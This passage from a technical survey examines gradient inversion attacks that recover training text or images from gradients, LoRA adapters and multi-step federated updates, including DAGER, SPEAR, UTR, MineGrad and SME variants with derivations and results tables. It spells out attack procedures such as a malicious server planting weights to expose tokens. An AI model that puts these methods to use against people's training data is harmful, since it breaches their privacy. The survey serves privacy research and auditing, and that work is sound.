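|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| SOMP (Li and Li) | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |

SOMP still recovered some text from batches of 128. But a language model helps write its candidate sentences, so an auditor can't assume a fluent passage was recovered verbatim.

DAGER's ROUGE-1 score fell from 99.2 for a single review to 58.4 for four. The drop is surprising because the four reviews have at most 2,048 tokens, half the limit. Li and Li conclude that mixing several long documents makes recovery harder than length alone does. The number of examples can therefore matter in practice even when the rank condition holds, since the attacker has to separate several similar texts.

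I would not lean heavily on their DAGER figures.

Li and Li's version of the attack also scored 68.2 on ROUGE-1 for eight reviews on GPT-2. Eight long reviews would contain far more tokens than GPT-2 has dimensions (768), and in the original tests the attack recovered almost nothing under such conditions. Li and Li do not explain the difference.

The SOMP paper tested its attack on reviews in five languages with Qwen3-8B. For batches of 16, the score was 83.5 in English and 72.8 in French. The paper suggests that French may score lower because its words break into more tokens, which makes the sequences longer and gives the attacker more combinations to search.

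### Separating inputs without a vocabulary

Even well below the rank limit, the gradient alone does not show which vectors in its span are the real inputs. The original two-token example had the inputs (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), with output gradients (1, −1) and (2, 1). The inputs (1, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1), with output gradients (1, −1) and (1, 2), produce exactly the same gradient:

row 1 = 1 × (1, 1, 3) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 4)

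row 2 = −1 × (1, 1, 3) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (−1, 1, −1)

The vocabulary settles the matter for text, but with images the attacker needs some other way to choose among infinitely many factorisations.

*SPEAR* (2024) describes a way to do this when a rectified linear unit (ReLU) follows the layer. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If an image makes one of the layer's outputs negative, a tiny change in that output has no effect on the loss, so the corresponding entry of the image's output gradient is exactly zero. In an untrained network, this happens for about half the entries. Combining the gradients of two images removes many of these zeros. For example, (3, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 4, 0) have two zeros each, but their sum, (3, 1, 6, 0), has only one.

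The attacker first factors the gradient into two thin matrices, G = LR. For a batch of b images, L has b columns and R has b rows. Some unknown b × b matrix Q converts these into the true output gradients, LQ, and the true images, Q⁻¹R. The attacker then looks for Q one column at a time:

1. Pick b − 1 rows of L at random and find the direction q that gives zero on all of them. If one image's output gradient is zero in all those rows, q is normally the right column of Q, apart from its scale.
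2. Compute Lq and count the zeros. A correct column gives about half zeros and a mixture gives far fewer, so the attacker can discard most wrong answers.
3. From the remaining candidates, choose the b columns whose zeros best match the negative outputs that the reconstructed images would produce.
4. Work out the scales from the gradient of the bias, a constant that the layer adds to each output.

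The random picks make recovery slow for large batches. If half the entries are zero, about one pick in 26,000 succeeds for 20 images, and one in 670,000 for 25. SPEAR exactly recovered batches of up to about 25 photographs from networks up to 2,000 units wide, in around a minute per batch.

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random picks with a guided search. The attacker starts from a random direction q and gradually adjusts it to reduce the sum of the absolute values of the entries in Lq, which favours vectors with many zeros. The tests allowed a million starting points and used small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The table shows how many of 100 batches the attack recovered almost perfectly.

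| Width of the layer | Images per batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

The paper illustrates its results with a successful batch of 210 images, but 93% of batches that size failed. They failed because the search for zeros stopped working at batch sizes far below the limit set by the rank condition. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a layer 4,000 units wide could in principle keep up to 3,072 images independent.

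Both attacks require a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU, and a batch no larger than the layer's input or output width. The inputs and output gradients must also be linearly independent. Kalikman and colleagues point out that the ReLU requirement limits the use of these attacks on standard language models.

In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas later removed the need for exact zeros. Their attack adjusts dummy images until their gradient matches the real one, while keeping the inputs to each fully connected layer in or near the span of that layer's gradient. The reconstructions are only approximate.

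They also found that an attacker can narrow the span by dividing a row of the gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient. This gives a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that add up to one. In the two-token example, the bias gradient is (1, −1) + (2, 1) = (3, 0). Dividing row 1 by 3 gives one third of the first input plus two thirds of the second. Row 2 is unusable because its bias gradient entry is zero. With enough usable rows, the attacker can replace the plane with the line through the two inputs, which excludes (1, 1, 3).

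The results depend heavily on the network. Bouros and Liavas measured visual difference with LPIPS, where lower is better. They first used a network 512 units wide with LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of removing them. For batches of 128 images from the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, one version of their attack scored 0.092, compared with 0.274 for the older Cocktail Party Attack. At 256 images, the scores were 0.331 and 0.394. With ordinary ReLU, the older attack scored better at every batch size from 32 upwards, because ten or fewer units in the second layer were active, too few to determine the span. All these scores are averages over only five batches.

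The attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size either, and guessing too high often helps. When the attacker assumed 32 images for a true batch of 16 from CIFAR-10, the same version's score improved from 0.161 to 0.034, largely because duplicate reconstructions filled the extra places. The score counted only the best 16 reconstructions, which assumes that an attacker can recognise bad ones. This assumption is reasonable for images but less so for text, because a wrong sentence can look normal.

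### The limit for the example adapter

One batch for the example adapter contains 16 × 200 = 3,200 tokens, which is below the hidden dimension of 4,096. Batch size alone would therefore not prevent recovery from a single full gradient of the unadapted model. The span would fill at most 78% of the space, leaving a wrong candidate with at least 896 independent conditions to satisfy. (The adapter's own gradients are subject to a much tighter limit, set by its rank.)

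The margin is small, however. At 256 tokens per example, the batch would reach 4,096 tokens and could fill the space. At 512 tokens per example, only seven examples would fit below the limit. Both lengths are ordinary for fine-tuning data, although *DAGER* describes its condition as almost always satisfied for practical language models. A wider model allows larger batches. Llama 3.1 70B has a hidden dimension of 8,192, enough for 40 examples of 200 tokens.

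Gradient accumulation can also push a batch over the limit. Developers who lack the memory for a large batch often process several small ones, add up their gradients and then update the weights. Because the weights don't change between the small batches, the sum is the gradient of one large batch. Accumulating over four batches of 16 would give the example adapter 12,800 tokens per step, more than three times the hidden dimension. Splitting a batch across several processors and combining their gradients has the same effect.

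An attacker might still recover some of the words from such a step. In a Llama-style model, the first layer's span depends on the number of distinct tokens, and 12,800 tokens of similar text could easily contain fewer than 4,096 different ones. The span check could then identify which tokens were used. But the second layer would receive many more distinct vectors, enough to fill its space, so the attacker could no longer use its gradient to put the words in order.

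## How much does a low adapter rank hide?

One batch for the example adapter has 3,200 tokens, which would be under the limit of 4,096 if the training program updated the whole weight matrix. But LoRA freezes that matrix and the program computes gradients only for A and B, so an observer receives two thin products of G rather than G itself.

### The gradients of A and B

A weight matrix with a LoRA adapter turns an input x into

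y = Wx + s × B(Ax)

where s = α / r is the fixed scale. A compresses x to r numbers, and B expands them to full length again. Both are ordinary weight matrices, so the earlier identity holds for each of them: the gradient is the sum, over all tokens, of the output gradient times the input.

The inputs to B are the compressed vectors Axᵢ, and its output gradients are s × δᵢ. The inputs to A are the token vectors xᵢ themselves. Its output gradients are the δᵢ passed back through B, or s × Bᵀδᵢ. This gives

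gradient of B = s × Σ δᵢ(Axᵢ)ᵀ = s × GAᵀ

gradient of A = s × Σ (Bᵀδᵢ)xᵢᵀ = s × BᵀG

Here G is the gradient the full matrix would have at the same weights. The scale s doesn't change any span, so the examples below omit it.

A's gradient is more useful to an attacker than B's. It has r rows of full length d, each a weighted sum of the token vectors. The rows span at most r directions of input space, which is 16 for the example adapter, compared with up to 3,200 for G. B's gradient has 4,096 rows, but each is only 16 numbers long because A has already compressed every token to 16 numbers.

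B starts at zero, so BᵀG is zero at the first training step. A's gradient is therefore also zero, and the first batch changes only B. After one step of plain SGD, B equals −ηs × G₁A₀ᵀ, where A₀ is A's random starting value. From the second step on, A's gradient is nonzero, but its rows mix the tokens in proportions that depend on the earlier batches.

### The small example at rank 1

The earlier two-token batch had the inputs (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and its full gradient had the rows (1, 2, 4) and (−1, 1, −1). With a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column of two numbers. Suppose that B is (1, 0) when the batch arrives. Then

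BᵀG = 1 × (1, 2, 4) + 0 × (−1, 1, −1) = (1, 2, 4)

The attacker now sees one row, which spans a line. Neither input lies on that line, since (1, 0, 2) is 1.07 away and (0, 1, 1) is 0.53 away, so the span check rejects both true tokens. It accepts only multiples of (1, 2, 4), which was never in the batch. With oversized batches, the check fails in the opposite way, by accepting every candidate.

B's gradient doesn't help the attacker here either. If A is (1, 1, 0), it compresses both inputs to 1, and B's gradient is (3, 0). Any candidate also compresses to a single number, so the attacker can't use this gradient to test it.

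Other values of B would give other mixtures. If B were (1, −2), the visible row would be (3, 0, 6), which is three times the first input. The second token drops out because its output gradient, (2, 1), is perpendicular to (1, −2). But an honest-but-curious observer cannot choose B, and nothing in ordinary training pushes B toward a value that isolates one input.

In general, a span check on one LoRA matrix works only if the batch has no more independent token vectors than the adapter's rank. For the example adapter, the batch has 200 times as many tokens as the rank, and even one 200-token example has more than twelve times as many.

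An attacker can raise the limit slightly by stacking the gradients of the A matrices within a layer. The query and value matrices receive the same inputs, so stacking the gradients of their two A matrices gives up to 32 directions. If the key matrix also had an adapter, the maximum would be 48. Stacking different layers doesn't work in the same way, because each layer receives different vectors.

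### DAGER on a LoRA adapter

*DAGER* includes one LoRA experiment, using Llama 3.1 8B and batches of four film-review extracts. It runs the usual span checks on A's gradient instead of the full matrix's. Because B starts at zero, it first trains the adapter for three epochs so that A's gradient has enough rank. The attack worked well, scoring 94.8 on ROUGE-1 and 94.2 on ROUGE-2.

The adapter in this test had rank 256. Four extracts of typical length contain about 110 words at most, so they fit easily. *DAGER* describes this rank as standard for Llama 2, but it is 16 times the median in the census of public adapters. At rank 16, the same condition would allow less than one typical extract. The result confirms that the method works on LoRA, but it provides little evidence about how well the method works on the adapters that most people publish.

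*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) ran DAGER at lower ranks on 16-token texts from Yahoo Answers. The reconstructions became much worse once the rank fell below 16, as the derivation predicts.

### Bottleneck adapters

Chen and colleagues report that their attack, UTR, achieves near-perfect recovery from adapters with batches of up to 128 texts. But they used a different kind of adapter, the bottleneck adapter, which is a small network inserted between the layers of a frozen model. Its first layer narrows each vector and its second widens the result again, with a ReLU in between.

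In the first of UTR's two stages, the attacker uses the adapter directly behind the embedding table. For each neuron in the narrowing layer, the attacker divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get a mixture of the inputs that activated the neuron. The attacker then runs a span check on every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens that pass form the word bag.

In the second stage, the attacker builds sentences from the word bag one token at a time, as in DAGER, but checks them against the next adapter's gradient. Before each check, filters remove sequences that repeat a word immediately, break grammar rules or make too little sense. The filters save a lot of computation, but they could remove unusual text, such as a backdoor trigger made of random characters.

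Chen and colleagues prove that the space spanned by these mixtures has at most as many dimensions as the narrowing layer has neurons. The attack therefore cannot recover more tokens than the layer has neurons. In 1,280 trials on CoLA, with batches of 1 to 256 sentences, the number of tokens they could recover always stayed slightly below this limit.

The paper's main tests used a bottleneck half as wide as the model. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for the larger batches. The width for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, follows from the hidden dimension listed in the paper.

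| Model and bottleneck width | Dataset | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 640 | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Large, 640 | SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large, 640 | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2,048 | All three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The bottleneck width seems to explain the failures on GPT-2 Large better than the model's one-way attention, which Chen and colleagues suggest as the cause. Qwen2.5-7B also has one-way attention and didn't fail. At the datasets' average lengths, 64 texts from SST-2 or Rotten Tomatoes contain more than 1,200 words, about twice the bottleneck width of 640.

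Some of the successes are harder to explain. At the average length, 128 CoLA sentences contain nearly 1,000 words, also well above 640. Repeated words could explain the attack's success in the first stage but not in the second, and the paper does not discuss how the attack got a perfect score there. Its comparison with DAGER is also weak. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of that attack, saying that no code was public, but the *DAGER* paper links to its code.

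These results are not about LoRA, although the abstract refers to "low-rank adapters" and the introduction gives LoRA as an example of an adapter. Chen and colleagues state that the attack "would not directly apply to other PEFT approaches" (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, covers methods that train only a few weights). LoRA matrices have no ReLU between them and normally no biases, so the attacker cannot compute the ratios that UTR relies on.

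The difference in width matters even more. A bottleneck half as wide as the example's base model would have 2,048 neurons, 128 times the example adapter's rank. When Chen and colleagues narrowed the bottleneck to a quarter and an eighth of the model's width, their attack became less accurate.

### Tampering with the model beforehand

Sami and colleagues get past the rank limit on real LoRA adapters, but their attacker is a malicious server. Before training, it sends the victim a base model and LoRA matrices that it has altered to make the gradients readable.

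In the small example, B = (1, −2) isolated the first token. MineGrad arranges this kind of isolation deliberately:

1. The server gives each position in the text a planted position vector, with values of about 100 and −100 in two entries that belong to that position alone.
2. It sets A to zero and fills B with zeros and ones that pick out the chosen entries. (The paper names the two matrices the other way round.) This reverses the usual starting values, so A's gradient is informative from the first step.
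3. It alters the rest of the network so that the planted values determine the proportions of each mixture. In each row of A's gradient, one token then far outweighs all the others.
4. It makes the early layers pass their inputs on almost unchanged. Different layers can then expose different positions in the same text.

A single layer still reveals at most r tokens, where r is the adapter rank. With rank 4, the server needs four layers to recover a 16-token text, and with rank 2 it needs eight. In tests on five datasets, the server recovered single 16-token texts perfectly or almost perfectly for three of four models. With batches of 64 texts, the server gets only an average of the tokens at each position and has to search the vocabulary for words that could have produced it. It recovered between 41.6% and 52.2% of the tokens in these batches, depending on the dataset.

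An auditor cannot use this method on a finished adapter because it requires altering the base model before fine-tuning. Sami and colleagues also make no attempt to keep the model accurate. They argue that the server needs only one round and may have the data before the victim notices that the model performs badly. An adapter trained this way would be of little use, so an auditor is unlikely to come across one.

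### LoRA on vision transformers

In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attack LoRA adapters on vision transformers without planting harmful weights. These models cut an image into square patches and process each patch like a token. Images have no vocabulary for a span check, so the attack goes back to gradient matching with a dummy image.

In early tests, this often produced images with their patches in the wrong places. Different starting points also led to different images with nearly the same gradient. Badiya and colleagues therefore took the dummy image from an image generator trained on similar pictures, which keeps the reconstruction realistic. They also had the server instruct clients to train extra position vectors in the model's layers.

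These position vectors get around the rank limit. Each has its own full-length gradient regardless of the adapter's rank, so the observer receives one such gradient for every patch in every layer that has them. Badiya and colleagues still call the server honest-but-curious because the additions don't harm accuracy, but an observer who cannot alter the model could not add them.

Badiya and colleagues measure success mainly by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which compares two images pixel by pixel. A higher PSNR means a closer match. For single small images from CIFAR-10 and an adapter of rank 128, the position vectors raised PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels. The gain was almost the same, 10.7 decibels, at rank 16, the lowest they tested. Each image has 64 patches, four times this rank. They conclude that lowering the rank does not by itself guarantee privacy, which is fair for a server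 that can also demand position gradients.

The main results also used adapters with both A and B initialized randomly. When B started at zero, as is standard, PSNR fell from 25.9 to 23.5 with the position vectors and from 15.8 to 13.5 without them. This fits the formulas above, since A's gradient is zero at the first step when B is zero.

Larger batches did more damage. With the position vectors, PSNR was 21.0 for four images, 13.7 for 16 and 11.8 for 32. In a further test, each client had 16 images and took several training steps before sending its update:

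| Local epochs | Batch size | Steps | PSNR without position vectors | PSNR with position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 11.0 | 13.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 10.8 | 13.6 |

The improvements are statistically significant, but the reconstructions are poor compared with those from a single image. GradViT, an older attack that uses no image generator, had a higher PSNR than the new attack in all four settings (about 14.0), although the new attack did better on LPIPS, which measures visual difference. Badiya and colleagues say their attack continues to improve with more local steps, but the gain from two steps to eight is only about 0.5 decibels, and the standard deviation in each setting is about 1.6.

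Most of the drop in PSNR seems to come from mixing 16 images together, since a single step on a batch of 16 gave almost the same result. The table therefore doesn't show that many steps are harmless. Eight steps is also far fewer than the example adapter's 1,875.

The paper compares MineGrad with PEFTLeak, a similar attack that plants weights in bottleneck adapters instead of LoRA. During a full run of federated training, PEFTLeak stopped recovering anything once the planted weights had changed. An auditor who receives an adapter at the end of training would face a similar problem.

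### How much data fits in an adapter?

An adapter's rank limits what a span check can find in one gradient. A separate question is whether a finished adapter has enough capacity to store its training data.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A language model gives every text a probability p, and a compression program that uses the model can store the text in about −log₂(p) bits. If a model trained on a particular text can store it in fewer bits than a model with only general knowledge of the language would need, the difference is how much the trained model has memorised.

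With ordinary text, it is hard to separate memorising from learning the language. Morris and colleagues therefore trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and enlarged the datasets until the models could store no more. Small GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added precision was not used to store data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this result together with an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge.

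Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement for LoRA. They used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possible tokens, so every sequence carries exactly 704 bits. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, a rank-16 adapter on all the matrices stored 3.40 bits per trained parameter, while a rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices alone stored 2.03.

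The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a more realistic model with half a billion weights. There, an attention-only adapter stored 0.53 bits per number, compared with 2.27 for an adapter on the other main matrices. This matters for the example adapter, which changes only attention matrices. It has 8.4 million trained numbers, so the estimates give very different capacities:

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per number | Capacity of the example adapter |
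|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-style models (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 30.2 million bits |
| Attention-only LoRA on the small model (Tan and colleagues) | 2.03 | 17.0 million bits |
| Attention-only LoRA on Qwen2.5-0.5B (Tan and colleagues) | 0.53 | 4.4 million bits |

The dataset has 10,000 × 200 = 2 million tokens. If each were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, it would carry about 15 bits, and the whole dataset would carry about 30 million bits. Only the highest capacity estimate is that large.

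Real text needs much less space because the base model can already predict much of it. If the base model needs an average of three bits per token, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens, the adapter has to supply at most 6 million bits. The middle capacity estimate is almost three times that amount, and the lowest is about three quarters of it. On the middle estimate, the adapter would be full at about 28,000 examples.

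These figures assume three bits per token, which is a guess, and unusual text such as passwords or rare names would need more. Nobody knows whether the measurements carry over to a model with 7 billion weights. The effect of rank is also uncertain. Tan and colleagues found that capacity per number rises with rank, but *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks can be more efficient. The second study tested how well adapters recalled material after a fixed amount of training, so the two studies may have measured different things.

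The largest difference between Tan and colleagues' experiments and the example adapter is the length of training. To find how much an adapter can store, Tan and colleagues trained for up to 256,000 steps with 512 sequences per step. For one rank-16 adapter, that meant about 32,000 passes through a dataset of 4,096 sequences. The example adapter is trained for only three passes through its data, so it probably stores far less than its capacity.

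The training method also matters. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in a training set's answers and compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the given answers, stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so received no reward for it. An auditor is very unlikely to recover such details from an adapter trained with GRPO, whatever its rank.

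### Why room for the data does not make it readable

Researchers can measure memorised bits only if they already have the text, because they have to give it to the model and calculate how many bits the model needs to encode it. An auditor looking for unknown text cannot use this method.

A model can also memorise a lot about a text without being likely to write it. If the base model needs 600 bits to encode a 200-token example and fine-tuning reduces this to 300, the adapter has memorised half of the example. But the fine-tuned model's probability of writing exactly that text without a prompt is still 2⁻³⁰⁰. Output alone doesn't prove memorisation either, because, as Morris and colleagues point out, people can get a language model to produce almost any string.

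Gradients have a related problem called identifiability, which is whether only one set of data could have produced the numbers the attacker sees. In the rank-1 example, the visible row (1, 2, 4) could come from the true inputs, (1, 0, 2) plus twice (0, 1, 1), but also from (1, 1, 3) plus (0, 1, 1), or from a single token with the vector (1, 2, 4). The row gives some information about the batch but doesn't determine its contents.

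With a full-size adapter, only one batch may well fit the gradient, because after the first step the attacker has about 8.4 million gradient numbers from a batch whose 3,200 tokens carry at most 48,000 bits. Finding that batch is hard because there are about 10¹⁴⁴⁰⁰ possible batches of that size. The span check avoids this search, but it fails when the rank is too low. The attacker then has to guess large parts of the batch at once and compare whole gradients, perhaps using a language model or image generator to suggest plausible guesses.

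The low rank therefore blocks the most effective known method, but a better method might still recover the data. Even if an auditor guessed the dataset correctly, confirming the guess would be difficult, because reproducing the finished adapter exactly would also require the order of the batches, the training settings and the random starting values of A.

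## What happens to the signal over many training steps?

The update from a full training run combines the gradients of many steps, and the training program computed each one at slightly different weights. For plain SGD at a constant learning rate, the sum given earlier becomes

ΔW = −η × [G₁(W₀) + G₂(W₁) + … + G_T(W_{T−1})]

where G_t(W_{t−1}) is the gradient of batch t at the weights the model had just before that step. The auditor knows the starting weights W₀ and the final weights W_T. Training overwrote all the weights in between, so the auditor cannot compute any of the gradients after the first at the right place, even for a correct guess of the data.

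Dividing ΔW by −ηT gives the average gradient over the run. The simplest attack treats this average as the gradient of the whole dataset at W₀. This is exactly right for one step, but the assumption gets worse with each further step as the weights move away from W₀.

### The mismatch in a model with two weights

For example, a model might have only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the loss ¼(16 − w₁)² + ⅛(16 − w₂)². Training starts at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 1. The gradient there is (−8, −4), so the first step moves the weights to (8, 4). The gradient is then (−4, −3), so the second step moves them to (12, 7).

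At the start, the gradient's first entry is twice its second. The ratio is only 1.71 in the total update, (12, 7), and falls to 1.37 after two more steps. An attacker who searches for data whose gradient at (0, 0) has a ratio of 1.37 will reject the true data.

The true data would fit the update if the gradient were computed at the right point. About 38% of the way along the straight line from (0, 0) to (12, 7), the gradient is (−5.71, −3.33), whose components have exactly the same ratio as the update's. The average of the weights before each step, (4, 2), also works, although it lies slightly off the line. The gradient there is (−6, −3.5), the exact average of the two real gradients. This match is exact only because the gradient of this loss changes at a constant rate as the weights move, which isn't generally true of a neural network.

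Xia and colleagues derive a limit on the mismatch for the true data at any chosen weights Ŵ:

mismatch ≤ L × (average distance from Ŵ to the weights before each step) + batch effect

L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move. The batch effect arises because each step uses only part of the data. Measuring from a point near the middle of the path can keep the average distance small, but when the path is longer, more of it is far from that point.

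More training steps also mean more data to recover. *AGIC* (2022) points out that when training runs for T steps on different batches of B examples, an attacker has to reconstruct T × B examples from an update no larger than that from a single step.

### Choosing a substitute for the hidden weights

One way to recover data after many training steps is to simulate the training. The attacker makes up a dataset, trains on it from the starting weights W₀ for the same number of steps, and adjusts the data until the simulated run ends at the real final weights W_T. Dimitrov and colleagues proposed an attack like this, DLFA, in 2022. It takes a lot of computation because each adjustment requires backpropagating through the whole simulated run.

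Zhu, Yao and Blaschko (2023), in *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)*, replaced the replay with a single point on the straight line between the known weights. (This is a different Zhu from the author of the original gradient-matching attack.) The point is

Ŵ = αW₀ + (1 − α)W_T

The attacker adjusts the dummy data and α, which lies between 0 and 1, to align the dummy gradient at Ŵ with W₀ − W_T. For two weights and infinitely small steps, a perfectly matching point provably exists under certain conditions. Larger networks have no such guarantee, but the method can work if the gradients stay close to one plane throughout training. In tests with 50 handwritten characters, more than 90% of each gradient's length lay in a single plane.

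The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, as PSNR in decibels. They describe reconstructions below 18 dB as visibly corrupted. The "no correction" column gives the results of treating the update as a gradient at W₀.

| Images | Epochs | Steps | No correction | DLFA | SME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 26.0 | 26.7 | 28.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 26.9 |
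| 10 | 50 | 50 | 16.4 | 24.3 | 24.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 17.9 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 100 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 250 | 12.1 | Out of memory | 18.3 |

DLFA would have needed 102 gigabytes of graphics memory for the last row, even though the network had only four layers. At 100 steps, a hundred attacks took 67.6 hours with DLFA and 1.6 hours with SME.

DLFA usually matched the observed update more closely than SME did, even where its reconstructed images were worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that several different datasets may lead from the same starting weights W₀ to the same final weights W_T. If so, a perfect simulation of the training run could still produce the wrong data.

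Xia and colleagues' NL-SME allows the point to leave the line, and evaluates the gradient at two places instead of one:

Ŵ = (1 − t)W₀ + tW_T + q

average gradient ≈ ½ × [G(Ŵ + hv) + G(Ŵ − hv)], where v = W_T − W₀

The attacker adjusts the position t, the sideways displacement q and the spacing h along with the images, and a penalty keeps q small. At 100 steps on CIFAR-100, using a single point on the line gave a PSNR of 21.5. Allowing the displacement raised this to 25.0, and adding the second gradient raised it to 26.1. Xia and colleagues tested between 5 and 250 steps and found that quality was highest at 25 and then declined.

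Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, go further in the same direction. Their attack, PI-SME, draws a curve from W₀ to W_T that bends toward an adjustable control point P, and averages the gradient at several places along it:

W(t) = (1 − t)²W₀ + 2t(1 − t)P + t²W_T

average gradient ≈ c₁G(W(t₁)) + c₂G(W(t₂)) + … + c_mG(W(t_m))

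The positions t₁ to t_m and the weights c₁ to c_m come from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method for estimating an average over an interval from a few points. The main tests use seven points.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya gave their method the true images and compared only directions, to measure the mismatch separately from the difficulty of finding the images. They scored the mismatch as one minus the cosine of the angle, so zero is a perfect match. At 100 steps, the best of all the true intermediate weights scored 0.0242, while two points on the fitted curve scored 0.0079. At 250 steps, the scores were 0.0446 and 0.0136. The best single point also moved from 44% of the way along the path to 71%, so an attacker can't assume the middle is best.

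Both papers report PSNR for CIFAR-100 and for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters:

| Attack | Tested by | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 250 steps | FEMNIST, 100 steps | FEMNIST, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SME | Ghosh and Bhattacharya | 21.9 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| NL-SME, earlier version | Ghosh and Bhattacharya | 25.8 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| NL-SME, current version | Xia and colleagues | 26.1 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
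| PI-SME | Ghosh and Bhattacharya | 26.5 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

Ghosh and Bhattacharya report that PI-SME beats NL-SME by about 3 decibels at 250 steps on CIFAR-100, but they compared it with an earlier version of NL-SME that used one point on the curve. The current version scores slightly higher than PI-SME, although the two scores come from separate experiments. The methods have also become very similar. NL-SME starts its search at the midpoint of the line with a spacing of 1/√12, which gives the same two points as Gauss–Legendre quadrature.

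These attacks clearly extend gradient matching to longer runs, but there are two reasons to doubt they would help an auditor of language models. Every 250-step run in the tables is long because the client trained on the same few images 50 times, whereas a real fine-tune is usually long because it has a lot of data. Reconstruction quality also fell as the number of images grew. Zhu and colleagues tested up to 200 images and wrote that no existing attack could recover a few hundred.

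The attacks also use known or previously recovered labels. For an image, the label is a single category, such as "bicycle". For a model that predicts the next token, the labels are the tokens of the text itself, so an attacker who knew them would have nothing left to recover. When Kalikman and colleagues ran the gradient-matching attack LAMP without labels on a language model, it recovered nothing, even from a single text.

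### Text from up to 80 steps

The span check copes with repeated steps better than gradient matching does, at least in the first attention layer. If the embedding table is frozen, the vector xᵢ that enters this layer for token i is the same at every step. Only its output gradient δᵢ changes. The contributions of each token can therefore be grouped together:

ΔW = −η × Σ (δᵢ at step 1 + δᵢ at step 2 + … + δᵢ at step T) xᵢᵀ

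For steps whose batch doesn't contain token i, δᵢ is zero. The result has the same form as one gradient over the whole dataset. Under plain SGD, the rows of the summed update therefore stay in the span of all the token vectors used in training, however many steps there were. (*DAGER* treats the first-layer inputs as fixed in every case, but a full fine-tune that also trains the embedding table would change them.)

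In later layers, the input vectors depend on weights that training is changing, so they drift. Suppose a token's vector in the second layer is (1, 0, 2) at the first step and (1, 0.3, 2) at the second, with output gradients (1, −1) and (1, 1). The rows of the summed gradient are

row 1 = 1 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (1, 0.3, 2) = (2, 0.3, 4)

row 2 = −1 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (1, 0.3, 2) = (0, 0.3, 0)

One token now spans two dimensions, and an unrelated candidate such as (1, 5, 2) passes the check. If the attacker discards the weaker direction, the original vector (1, 0, 2) lies about 0.15 from the remaining direction. DAGER needs the second layer to recover word order, so it relies on the drift being small.

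*DAGER* tests the effect of many training steps in a FedAvg experiment on GPT-2, where a client trains on 16 film-review extracts. The default run uses 10 epochs, batches of four and a learning rate of 0.0001, and each of the other runs changes one setting.

| Setting | Steps | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 95.4 | 94.7 |
| 2 epochs | 8 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| 5 epochs | 20 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
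| 20 epochs | 80 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| Batches of 2 | 80 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| Batches of 8 | 20 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Batches of 16 | 10 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 40 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Learning rate 0.0005 | 40 | 84.2 | 82.2 |

The learning rate had the largest effect, as one would expect if drift is the main problem. Going from 8 steps to 80 reduced recovery by only a few points, but the extra steps added no new text. Even after 20 epochs, the model had trained on the same sixteen extracts, which at typical length contain at most about 430 words, well below GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The experiment is good evidence that repeated training on a small dataset does not hide the data, but it doesn't test what happens when later steps bring in new examples.

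Li and Li ran a similar test with SOMP, also on GPT-2 and film reviews, and got almost the same scores. ROUGE-1 was 99.1 after 2 epochs and 95.7 after 20.

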